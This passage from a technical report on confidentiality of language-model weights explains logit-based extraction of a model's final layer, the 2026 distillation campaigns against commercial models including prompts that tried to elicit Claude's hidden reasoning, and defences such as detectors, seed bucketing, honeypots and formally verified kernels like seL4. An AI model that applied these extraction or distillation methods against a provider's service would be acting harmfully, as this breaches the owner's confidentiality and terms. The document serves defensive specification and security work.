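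These attacks also assume that the client knows the architecture, can send any real numbers as input, and is querying a network that calculates with high precision. A language model's client can send only tokens. Carlini and colleagues add that language models are orders of magnitude larger and have attention and other components that the attacks can't handle. Work on transformers, the architecture of most language models, is still at an early stage. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers structure from one type of block, but only for an attacker who can choose the block's inputs and read its raw outputs, which on a weight server means an intruder rather than a client. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses a simplified setting and claims no immediate implications.

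### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues started at the other end of the model. The last step before softmax multiplies a hidden vector h, which summarises the text so far, by a weight matrix W:

z = Wh.

W has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d entries in h. The hidden size, d, is much smaller than v, so a list of v logits contains only d independent numbers.

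Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden size of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The client sees neither W nor the hidden vectors, only the logits:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

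The third column is twice the second minus the first, and every further prompt would also give a combination of the first two, so the client concludes that the hidden size is 2. In general, n answers form a matrix Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q (the number of independent columns) can't exceed d, and it reaches d once the client has enough varied prompts.

Together, the first two columns also reveal WG, a distorted form of W. The columns of G are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1), which the client doesn't know. The client can't separate W from G, because a model with final layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h gives the same logits.

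Services usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but for any one prompt the two differ only by a constant, which can be removed by subtracting the mean from each list. Rounding errors make the columns slightly independent, so the researchers calculated singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each direction, and looked for a sudden drop. This gave the hidden size to within 1 for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal hidden size of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

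### Results on commercial models

No commercial service returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's service returned the five highest log-probabilities and let customers add a bias to a token's logit. A customer could raise each token's bias enough to bring the token into the top five and reveal its log-probability, and so piece together the whole list over many queries.

Showing less would not have been enough, because a service that shows only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1 still reveals the probabilities of other tokens. Applying this bias to another token with probability p multiplies that token's weight before normalization by 1/e and raises the top token's log-probability by −ln(1 − p(1 − 1/e)). The customer can calculate p from this rise, which is 0.065 when p = 0.1.

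OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five models and confirmed the sizes they found:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

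"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting the final layer of ada and babbage, then deleting the data. After correcting for the unknown linear transformation G, the typical error was below 0.0007 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true embedding size was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs had inflated the estimate. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on defences, while Finlayson and colleagues argued that the leak's benefits to customers outweigh its harm, because outsiders can use it to check which model a service is running.

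In the four-token model, every answer satisfies z₃ = z₁ + z₂ and z₄ = 2z₁ − z₂. The logits (1, 1, 3, 1) can't come from this model, since 1 + 1 is not 3. Such relations act as a signature that identifies the model. A client who knows them also needs only two logits to calculate the other two. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of calls needed for a full list of logits from 20,000 to 800. Once clients share the relations, part of the secret is already public for any new model version that keeps the old final layer.

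### What stayed hidden

The final layer is a small part of a large model. If the example server's model has a hidden size of 8,192, its final layer holds 200,000 × 8,192 ≈ 1.6 billion of its 500 billion weights, or 0.3%. G accounts for 67 million unknown numbers within that layer. Because the layers below are nonlinear, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover them. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

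A client can learn more about G, but for a large model this takes a great deal of money and computation. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the final layer, so the vector always lies on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and a client who works out the ellipsoid's shape knows G up to a rotation. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, which is 5 for the four-token model and about 34 million for a hidden size of 8,192. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) recovers the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters. The paper estimates that collecting enough answers would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The calculation takes time proportional to d⁶, which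 would mean thousands of years for the largest of these models with the paper's software.

Quantisation might help an attacker find G exactly, because if every weight must be one of 16 values, almost every choice of G gives a matrix containing other values. Carlini and colleagues note that finding the right G is NP-hard in general, but that describes the worst case, and a particular model might be easier. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

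### What a correct server would have prevented

A fully correct server with a proved release policy would not have prevented this attack, because every query used documented settings and the policy permitted every reply. Carlini and colleagues assumed a service that reveals nothing except its answers, which is how the simulation-based property defines the ideal service. The simulator could therefore have run the same attack and obtained the same matrix.

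Only a change of policy could help, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The researchers had suggested several options:

- removing logit bias, or replacing it with a list of banned tokens;
- refusing requests that combine bias with log-probabilities;
- adding noise to the logits;
- padding the final layer with fake dimensions, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

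Providers took time to restrict their interfaces. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still offered logit bias and the top token's log-probability, which together let a customer calculate the log-probability of any other token. By October 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers now show at most the chosen token's log-probability and no longer accept a bias. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, say that most return only text.

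Once the policy has changed, a proof becomes useful. It can show that no forgotten request setting brings the old field back.

### What narrower interfaces still reveal

Ellis and colleagues tested how much a client can learn from one log-probability per sampled token, without logit bias. The client can't choose which token to see, so it samples repeatedly from many odd prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and emoji, for which thousands of next tokens are plausible. Once the same tokens have appeared for enough prompts to fill a matrix, the matrix's rank gives an estimate of the hidden size.

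On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the average error was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Reaching an error of 30% or less took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. The largest runs used about 800 billion tokens, nearly all of them input, because each answer was one token long. A quota on output alone would leave most of these tokens uncounted. The method doesn't recover weights, and it can't be used on a service that returns only text.

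Banned-token lists are a weaker defence than they seemed, because a customer who can ban the most likely token, ask again and ban the next one can learn the order of all the tokens without seeing any probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that full rankings reveal an approximation of the final layer, because tokens with similar weights tend to rise and fall together in the rankings. They tested this on a model with 70 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Short rankings were much safer, since a customer needed roughly the top 16,000 tokens before the recovered layer was closer to the real one than the final layer of a sibling model trained on similar data.

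Rankings can also help identify the model that produced them. In the four-token model, z₄ − z₁ always equals z₁ − z₂, so token 4 can outrank token 1 only if token 1 outranks token 2, which makes the order 2, 4, 1 impossible. An owner who has published some rankings can use such constraints to check whether a file offered as stolen weights is genuine. The check is very sensitive, since a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 made every full ranking in the test impossible.

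Finlayson and colleagues also proved that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This protects the signature from forgery, at least in the worst case, but it does not keep the layer confidential, because the same rankings reveal it approximately. Anyone who relies on a hardness result in a specification has to state whether the result covers only exact recovery.

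A client that sees only sampled tokens can estimate their probabilities by counting. For a token with probability p, the relative error after n samples is about 1/√(np). Measuring a one-in-a-million token to within 1% therefore takes 10 billion samples, and this gives only one entry in one column of the matrix. The 2024 attack is therefore impractical on a text-only service, but this does not rule out a better method.

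### Learning the distribution without the weights

Low rank also appears beyond the final layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges logits in a larger matrix, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible pair of continuation and next token. For many modern models, this matrix is approximately low rank.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that learns any such model from logit queries. The algorithm produces a new program whose outputs have nearly the same probabilities, but it never finds the original weights. Without logit queries, the problem looks much harder. Even models of rank 2 can encode noisy parities, which researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples alone. This hardness too is a worst case,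 and ordinary language may be easier.

The theorem doesn't yet threaten large models. It requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank d grows, like 1/dᶜ for some large constant C. On a model with about one billion parameters, the researchers found that the error fell only like 1/d^0.1, approximately. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024. When applied to a model with 8 million parameters, a simplified version of the algorithm did learn to produce readable sentences.

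A field can also reveal a model's behaviour while revealing few of its weights. If a service returns the 20 highest log-probabilities and their probabilities add up to 0.97, the only unknown is how the remaining 0.03 is split among the other tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that any two distributions consistent with this answer differ by at most 0.03 in the probability they give to any event. That may be precise enough for someone who wants to imitate the model.

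### A test for a proposed output field

These results suggest a procedure for an owner who is considering a new field. The running example is the release to research partners, each of whom may receive 100 log-probability responses.

1. Write the field as a function of the weights, the prompt and every setting that changes it, including its numerical precision. For the partners, this is the 20 highest log-probabilities at each step, at two bytes each, with no bias or banned tokens.

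2. Look for stronger fields that a client could build from it. Bias turned five log-probabilities into all of them, and bans turned single tokens into rankings. Test the new field together with all existing settings, since each may be harmless alone.

3. Count the numbers released and compare them with the unknowns. If a response has at most 1,000 tokens, one partner receives 100 × 1,000 × 20 = 2 million numbers. With a hidden size of 8,192, the rank method needs at least 8,192² ≈ 67 million. One partner can't carry it out, but 34 colluding partners would have enough numbers. Counting rules out this method only, and a client might still estimate the hidden size in some other way.

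4. Attack open models through the proposed interface. Their weights are known, so the testers can measure exactly how much they recovered. They should use several sizes, let the attack adapt to earlier answers, and compare the result with a sibling model's weights, since an error that looks small may be no better than a guess based on public models. The owner can then repeat the strongest attack on the real model in private.

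5. Extrapolate the cost to the full-size model and compare it with the budget of the largest group that might collude, counting input as well as output. The margin should be wide. Known relations between logits cut the price of a full list by a factor of 25 within a single paper.

6. Choose the pass mark before running the tests. "No exact copy of the final layer" is a much weaker requirement than "no estimate of the hidden size within 10%", and the owner should decide which one matters.

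7. Record the result in the specification as a dated assumption, with the attacks tried and the budget allowed. Repeat the tests when someone publishes a better attack, when a new version reuses old layers, or when the interface gains a setting. Carlini and colleagues recommended banned-token lists in 2024, and the ranking attack appeared two years later.

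## Copying a model's behaviour through its answers

A client who can't recover a single weight can still distil the model, and needs only plain text to do it. The client sends prompts, saves the answers and trains a student model to imitate the teacher, the model on the server. If q(y | x) is the probability that the student gives answer y to prompt x, training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average loss

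L = −(1/n) Σ ln q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

over the n saved pairs.

Suppose the teacher answers a prompt with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest. A student that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, even though the client never sees them. Computing the loss doesn't require the teacher's weights, so the student can have a different architecture and far fewer parameters.

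Distillation therefore does not violate any confidentiality property that a useful weight server can satisfy. Under the simulation-based property, for example, the simulator can train an equivalent student model on answers from the ideal service.

Clients can also ask the teacher to write practice tasks or to grade the student's attempts. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3 bits of information, but clients can use such grades to train the student by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts.

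### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
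| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers to get access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

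OpenAI and Google reported attacks in the same month. Lawfare reports that an attack on Google's Gemini used 100,000 queries. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that by September Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, and OpenAI had accused Moonshot-linked users of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

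*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes unsympathetic commentators who pointed to Anthropic's own record, including a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. After US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said in July that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and applied a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

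The US government has moved more slowly against the companies than its language might suggest. In April, the White House issued a memorandum promising to share information with AI developers, and a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A government panel also approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

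In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China dismissed these claims too. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's alleged targets, although anyone can download that model's weights.

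A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips in overseas data centres, but it doesn't regulate distillation.

### How little data a copy needs

Anthropic counted exchanges and gave no token totals. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, and each token carried the example server's maximum of 17.6 bits, the February campaigns took at most

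16,000,000 × 1,000 × 17.6 bits ≈ 282 billion bits ≈ 35 GB.

This is 3.5% of the example server's 1 TB of weights, and the server sells that many tokens in about an hour and a half. Answers of 10,000 tokens, which are plausible for long coding tasks, would raise the limit to 350 GB. But 17.6 bits per token is far too high for ordinary text, because most of its tokens are easy to predict. If the average token were as uncertain as a coin toss, the 16 billion tokens would carry only 2 GB of information.

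A cap on output can therefore protect the weights and still allow copying of the model's behaviour. If an owner could limit any group of colluding accounts to 100 GB in total, the group could collect at most a tenth of the weights file, but that is almost three times the size of all the answers from the February campaigns. Limits on single accounts would have made little difference either. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, or 670,000 tokens on the same assumption, which is far below the limit of 10 million in the earlier example of a query budget.

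So little data is enough because the student model can already read and write text, and needs examples only of what it does badly. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) used ten wordings of each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems and had a large open model answer them all. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on the answers raised its score on GSM8K, a test of such problems, from 24% to 73%. At 1,000 tokens each, 75,000 answers take up at most 165 megabytes.

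### Detecting the traffic

A single distillation prompt usually looks harmless. In Anthropic's example, the sender asks for a data analyst's view with complete reasoning, which many honest customers also want. A distillation campaign is recognisable because coordinated accounts send thousands of variations on the same request.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for this pattern statistically. Their detector turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, collects 1,500 prompts in a window and compares them with past normal traffic:

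D = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within normal traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 among the window's prompts, 0.3 among normal prompts, and 0.3 between the two sets. Then D = 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. For two samples of normal traffic, D would be close to 0. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds 95% of the values it finds between pairs of normal samples, so it needs no examples of attacks.

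The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal windows and caught every window that contained only attack prompts. It caught 94% of windows in which 10% of the prompts were attacks, and 59% when the share was 5%. In one test, attackers who chose more ordinary-looking prompts cut detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but their student's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The detector performed worse when attack prompts had slipped into its sample of normal traffic. When they made up 5% of that sample, 63% of normal windows set off the alarm, and the detector missed almost every window with the same share of attack prompts.

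These shares are large for a big service. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the example server handles 250 million exchanges a day. If the February campaigns had spread their 16 million exchanges over 100 days, those exchanges would have made up 0.06% of the server's traffic, far below any share Liu and colleagues tested. The operator would first have to group suspicious accounts by other clues, such as the shared payment methods and synchronised timing that Anthropic saw in DeepSeek's accounts. Checking all the traffic would also mean testing 167,000 windows a day, with about 500 false alarms.

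### Hiding the reasoning

Services that show only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none, withhold some of the best training material. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to obtain it by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic now looks for such prompts in its traffic.

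Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't prevent distillation, though. Diao and colleagues switched off their teacher's reasoning mode, and the student's score still rose from 24% to 73%, because an ordinary answer to a mathematics problem usually contains the working. Hiding the reasoning probably protects a model more on harder tasks, where the visible answer leaves out most of the search that led to it, but we can't tell from this experiment how much more.

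### Making the answers worse for training

Another approach is to change the answers. Diao and colleagues review a 2025 method by Savani and colleagues that steers the sampler towards tokens likely to harm a student model trained on them. Honest customers get those tokens too, so the service gets somewhat worse for everyone. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses only for suspected distillers, so this defence again depends on detecting them.

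Diao and colleagues propose lossless anti-distillation sampling, which changes only the sampling seeds, not the model or its probabilities. The server sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent to each bucket. It then computes the seed from the bucket, the count and a secret key. If two accounts each send their first prompt about the same geometry problem, they get the same seed and probably very similar answers. If one account asks twice, the count differs and the answers are independent. A distiller with many accounts therefore collects near-duplicates, while a customer with one account sees nothing unusual.

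In the simplest version, without prompts, every account receives the same sequence of outputs. A distiller with K accounts and T outputs from each then has T different examples instead of KT, and the guaranteed upper bound on the student's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts and 20,000 outputs each, the distiller has 20,000 different examples instead of a million, and the bound is about seven times larger.

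The measured effect on language models was smaller:

| Test and student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained under the defence | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
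| HumanEval (coding), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

Student models kept more than half of what they would have gained without the defence. The test also favoured the defence, because the distiller asked every question in ten wordings. A distiller who asked 75,000 different questions would lose less, since prompts in different buckets don't share seeds. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller who worked out the buckets could send all similar prompts through one account, or reword them so that they fall into different buckets.

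This defence can also make the real server fail the simulation-based confidentiality property, although the server leaks nothing about the weights. Two colluding accounts that send the same first prompt receive the same poem from the real server, whereas an ideal service that draws a new seed each time would almost certainly write two different poems. The owner can avoid this failure by writing the rule for choosing seeds into the release function.

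### Honeypots

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) try to make distillers waste their queries. For each subject, they collected 1,500 concepts that are true but useless for the tests a student model has to pass, such as the old medical theory of the four humours. They kept a concept only if training on it improved a trial model by no more than 0.02. Each concept's entry mentions three others.

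The server gives each session a suspicion score based on the length of the prompts, words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of queries so far. If the score passes a threshold, the server adds a sentence to its answers that mentions one of the useless concepts. A distiller whose software picks new topics from earlier answers will ask about that concept, receive three more to ask about, and keep using its queries on useless concepts.

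In medicine, finance and law, this lowered the student's agreement with the teacher by 6.2% on average, with no loss of accuracy for legitimate users. In the experiments, the attacker could make 100 to 2,000 queries, thousands of times fewer than MiniMax's 13 million. The trap is also less effective against a distiller who writes the prompts in advance, and splitting the queries across sessions delays it.

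### Checking who the customers are

Account verification is meant to keep distillers out. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that the fraudulent accounts had used most often, but has not published any measure of the effect. Query budgets depend on an assumption about how many accounts one group controls, and one reseller had 20,000.

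Verifying customers does not stop genuine ones from passing on answers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) says that copying a model by buying other people's conversations is hard to prevent.

Even so, the defences together seem to be having some effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Z.AI's next flagship model was late partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Constantin reports that a source told Reuters the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Both accounts are anonymous, and it isn't clear from them which safeguard made the difference. They also suggest that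 one company's defences may lead distillers to target its competitors.

### How close the copy comes to the original

A natural measure is the share of the gap that distillation closes:

(student's score after − student's score before) / (teacher's score − student's score before).

If a student's score rises from 40 to 70 and its teacher scores 90, the student has closed 60% of the gap. Nobody outside the companies can calculate this percentage for the models in the 2026 accusations, because doing so would require training the same student with and without the teacher's answers.

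Laboratory results show large gains on narrow skills, but may overstate how much the student learned from the teacher. Diao and colleagues tested their students without first giving them worked examples, which lowered the starting scores, so part of the jump from 24% to 73% may come from learning how to set out an answer. In their image experiment, a teacher with 777 million parameters scored 2.06 on a measure of image quality where lower is better. A student with 31 million parameters, trained on a million of the teacher's images, did much worse, scoring 8.50. The student's small size probably accounts for much of the gap.

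US officials' descriptions of the copies are hard to reconcile. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said that foreign companies could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models and instead made similar ones to sell more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). By July, the administration was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, the agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

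The scale of the distillation is evidence that the companies found the answers useful, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without them. Just Security, which favours strong action against the companies, noted when discussing the April measures that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one company. The September advisory named more companies and models but did not compare the models' performance with and without distillation.

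The Ministry of Commerce's counterargument is also weak. It cites the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against distillation, but MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its queries to a new Claude model. Its other point, that some Chinese models lead the world in certain abilities, is better, since a model trained only to imitate another would not normally surpass it, but a company can distil some abilities and develop others itself.

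The delays to new models at Z.AI and Moonshot are perhaps the most informative evidence so far. If stronger safeguards caused the delays, the answers were quite valuable to both companies. But both kept developing models, and Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November.

### Whether copying counts as leakage

One view is that a confidentiality specification should cover distillation, because the owner keeps the weights secret mainly to control the model's abilities. If a competitor can reproduce most of those abilities by training on the model's answers, a certificate that the weights are confidential gives false assurance. RAND's warning about distillation and the *SL5 Standard*'s protection of outputs both support this view.

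Dai and Dong show that a precise definition is possible. In their game, an attacker with a budget of B queries trains a student, and the attacker's advantage is

student's score on chosen tests after training − its score before.

The attacker wins if the advantage exceeds a threshold γ. An owner could require that no attacker wins.

This is hard to prove because the advantage depends on the student, the tests and the training method, none of which the owner controls, and a proof would have to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Dai and Dong do prove that their honeypot absorbs part of the attacker's budget, but only by assuming that the useless concepts are at least as unfamiliar as the useful ones to the student, a model the owner will never see.

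A strict version would also conflict with the purpose of the service, because the qualities customers pay for in an answer (clarity, correctness and shown working) also make it a good training example. A property of the server also can't distinguish theft from permitted use. Anthropic and Kratsios both call distillation legitimate in principle, and the server may send the same tokens to a licensed partner or to a reseller's fraudulent account.

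For these reasons resistance to distillation fits better in a separate, statistical requirement, with its own budget, tests and date. It should appear in the same document as the confidentiality property, so that nobody mistakes a proof of one for evidence of the other. For the example server, it might read:

*With 20 billion tokens of answers collected through 25,000 accounts, no attack tried before 1 December 2026 raised the chosen student's score on the chosen tests by more than 5 points above that of the same student trained on an equal amount of public data.*

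The comparison with public data matters because almost any good practice material improves a weak student.

A defence that alters answers to prevent copying can also give an intruder a way to leak the weights. If the release policy lets the server alter its answers to suspected distillers without specifying how, an intruder can mark an accomplice's account as suspect and hide pieces of the weights in the altered answers. The policy should define the altered answer exactly, as a function of the weights, the prompt, the seed and a suspicion flag, and a component with no access to the weights should set the flag.

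## Proving the property: what machine-checked systems have shown

Estimates of what clients can learn from permitted answers assume that the server sends nothing else, and someone has to prove this for the actual program. Several teams have produced machine-checked proofs of confidentiality for operating-system kernels, hypervisors, enclaves and small security devices. None of these systems runs a large model on GPUs, but the same methods could work for the smaller parts of a weight server, and the published figures suggest how much work such a proof would take.

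### Checking one step at a time

Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs of any length. Unwinding conditions reduce its proof to checks on single steps. If every kind of step satisfies the conditions, noninterference holds for all runs.

Suppose a small kernel divides a weight server into three partitions, each with its own memory: the inference stack, the output gate, and a delivery program that communicates with clients. The policy allows information to flow from inference to the gate, from the gate to delivery, and from delivery to inference, since prompts have to get in. The kernel runs one partition at a time on a fixed schedule.

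Let s and t be two states that the machine could reach. They agree on a partition if its contents are the same in both. Murray and colleagues proved the following condition for every partition p in seL4, a small operating-system kernel:

if s and t agree on p and on the scheduler, and also on the running partition if it may send to p, then they still agree on p after one step.

In the example, the verifier has to check cases such as these:

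- Inference runs, and p is delivery. The policy allows no direct flow between them, so s and t may contain different weights, and delivery must still end up the same. If the step wrote a weight into memory that delivery can read, delivery would contain 3 after one run and 4 after the other, and the condition would fail.
- Inference runs, and p is the gate. This flow is legal, so the verifier may assume that s and t agree on inference too. The remaining task is to show that nothing else affects the gate.
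- Delivery sends a prompt, and p is delivery itself. If the kernel replied "inbox full", the reply would depend on how fast the inference stack was working, which depends on the weights. The kernel therefore has to give the same reply whether or not the inbox is full.

Cases like the last one were among the hardest in the seL4 proof. The kernel has to read the state of a message channel to use it, so the team had to consider every state the channel might be in and show that the sender couldn't tell those states apart.

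The rest of the proof is by induction. If two runs start in states that agree and every step preserves the agreement, the runs agree after any number of steps. A kernel with 50 kinds of step has up to 50¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 steps, but the verifier has to check only the 50 kinds of step.

The condition has to hold only for states the machine can reach, so the verifier also needs invariants that describe those states. For example, if the gate reads each token from an address stored in a variable, the verifier must first prove that the address always points to the token buffer. If the address could point to the weights, the gate's step would fail the condition. Finding and proving such invariants took much of the effort in seL4's original correctness proof.

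### From the specification to the code

Checking these conditions on thousands of lines of C would be slow, so verifiers usually check them on an abstract specification and then prove that the code refines it. If C is the code and A the specification, this means that for every starting state s and every sequence of actions a,

execution(C, s, a) ⊆ execution(A, s, a).

The usual proof pairs each state of the code with a state of the specification and checks that every operation preserves the pairing. For example, the gate's specification might store its open requests as the set {17, 42}, while the code stores them in a four-slot array: 42, empty, 17, empty. The two states match if the numbers in the array are the members of the set. To close request 42, the specification removes it from the set and the code empties the first slot. Both now contain only 17, so they still match. If the array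 could contain 42 twice, emptying one slot would leave the request open and the proof would fail, so the verifier needs an invariant that rules out duplicates.

Like the dishonest sampler, ordinary code can leak through choices that the specification leaves open. Suppose the specification lets the gate give a new request any free slot number, and the code always picks the lowest. A client who receives slot 3 learns that slots 0, 1 and 2 are in use. In seL4, Murray and colleagues found several cases where the kernel used hidden details of its memory to make choices that programs could see. They had to write those details into the specification and repair the earlier proofs.

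### seL4

The 2013 seL4 proof covers all 8,830 lines of C in the kernel. It establishes nonleakage, a form of intransitive noninterference that hides each partition's contents from the others but not how long it runs. Those times reveal no secrets because seL4 runs partitions on a fixed public schedule.

The abstract specification has 4,970 lines. The project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of effort. Adding the scheduler took 2 person-months, removing visible choices from the specification took 23, and the security proof took 26. A proof directly on the C code would have taken far more work.

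The team found no leak that required a change to existing code. Outside the scheduler, they made one minor change to the C code, to simplify verification. But they found features of the kernel that a secure configuration has to avoid. One involves capabilities, which are unforgeable references that carry access rights. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own capability could detect whether another partition still has one. The team prevents this by putting a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a container that no partition can open, so the last copy is never deleted.

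The kernel also doesn't keep one partition's hardware interrupts separate from another's, so the theorem allows only the timer interrupt. Device drivers therefore have to check their devices repeatedly for new data.

The theorem also rests on assumptions about everything around the C code:

| Assumption in 2013 | What could go wrong on a weight server |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker are correct | Correct C becomes machine code that leaks |
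| 450 lines of assembly code are correct | The kernel skips an operation that clears a cache |
| The boot code is correct | A partition starts with access to the weights |
| The hardware matches its model | A register missing from the model keeps data from the previous partition |
| The machine has one processor | Two partitions run at once, which the model doesn't include |
| Devices can't access memory directly | A network card reads the weights |
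| Timing is outside the model | A client learns from how long an answer takes |

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer have to trust the compiler and linker on certain processor types, because an automatic tool verifies the resulting machine code. The proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel, but not timing channels, according to the same page.

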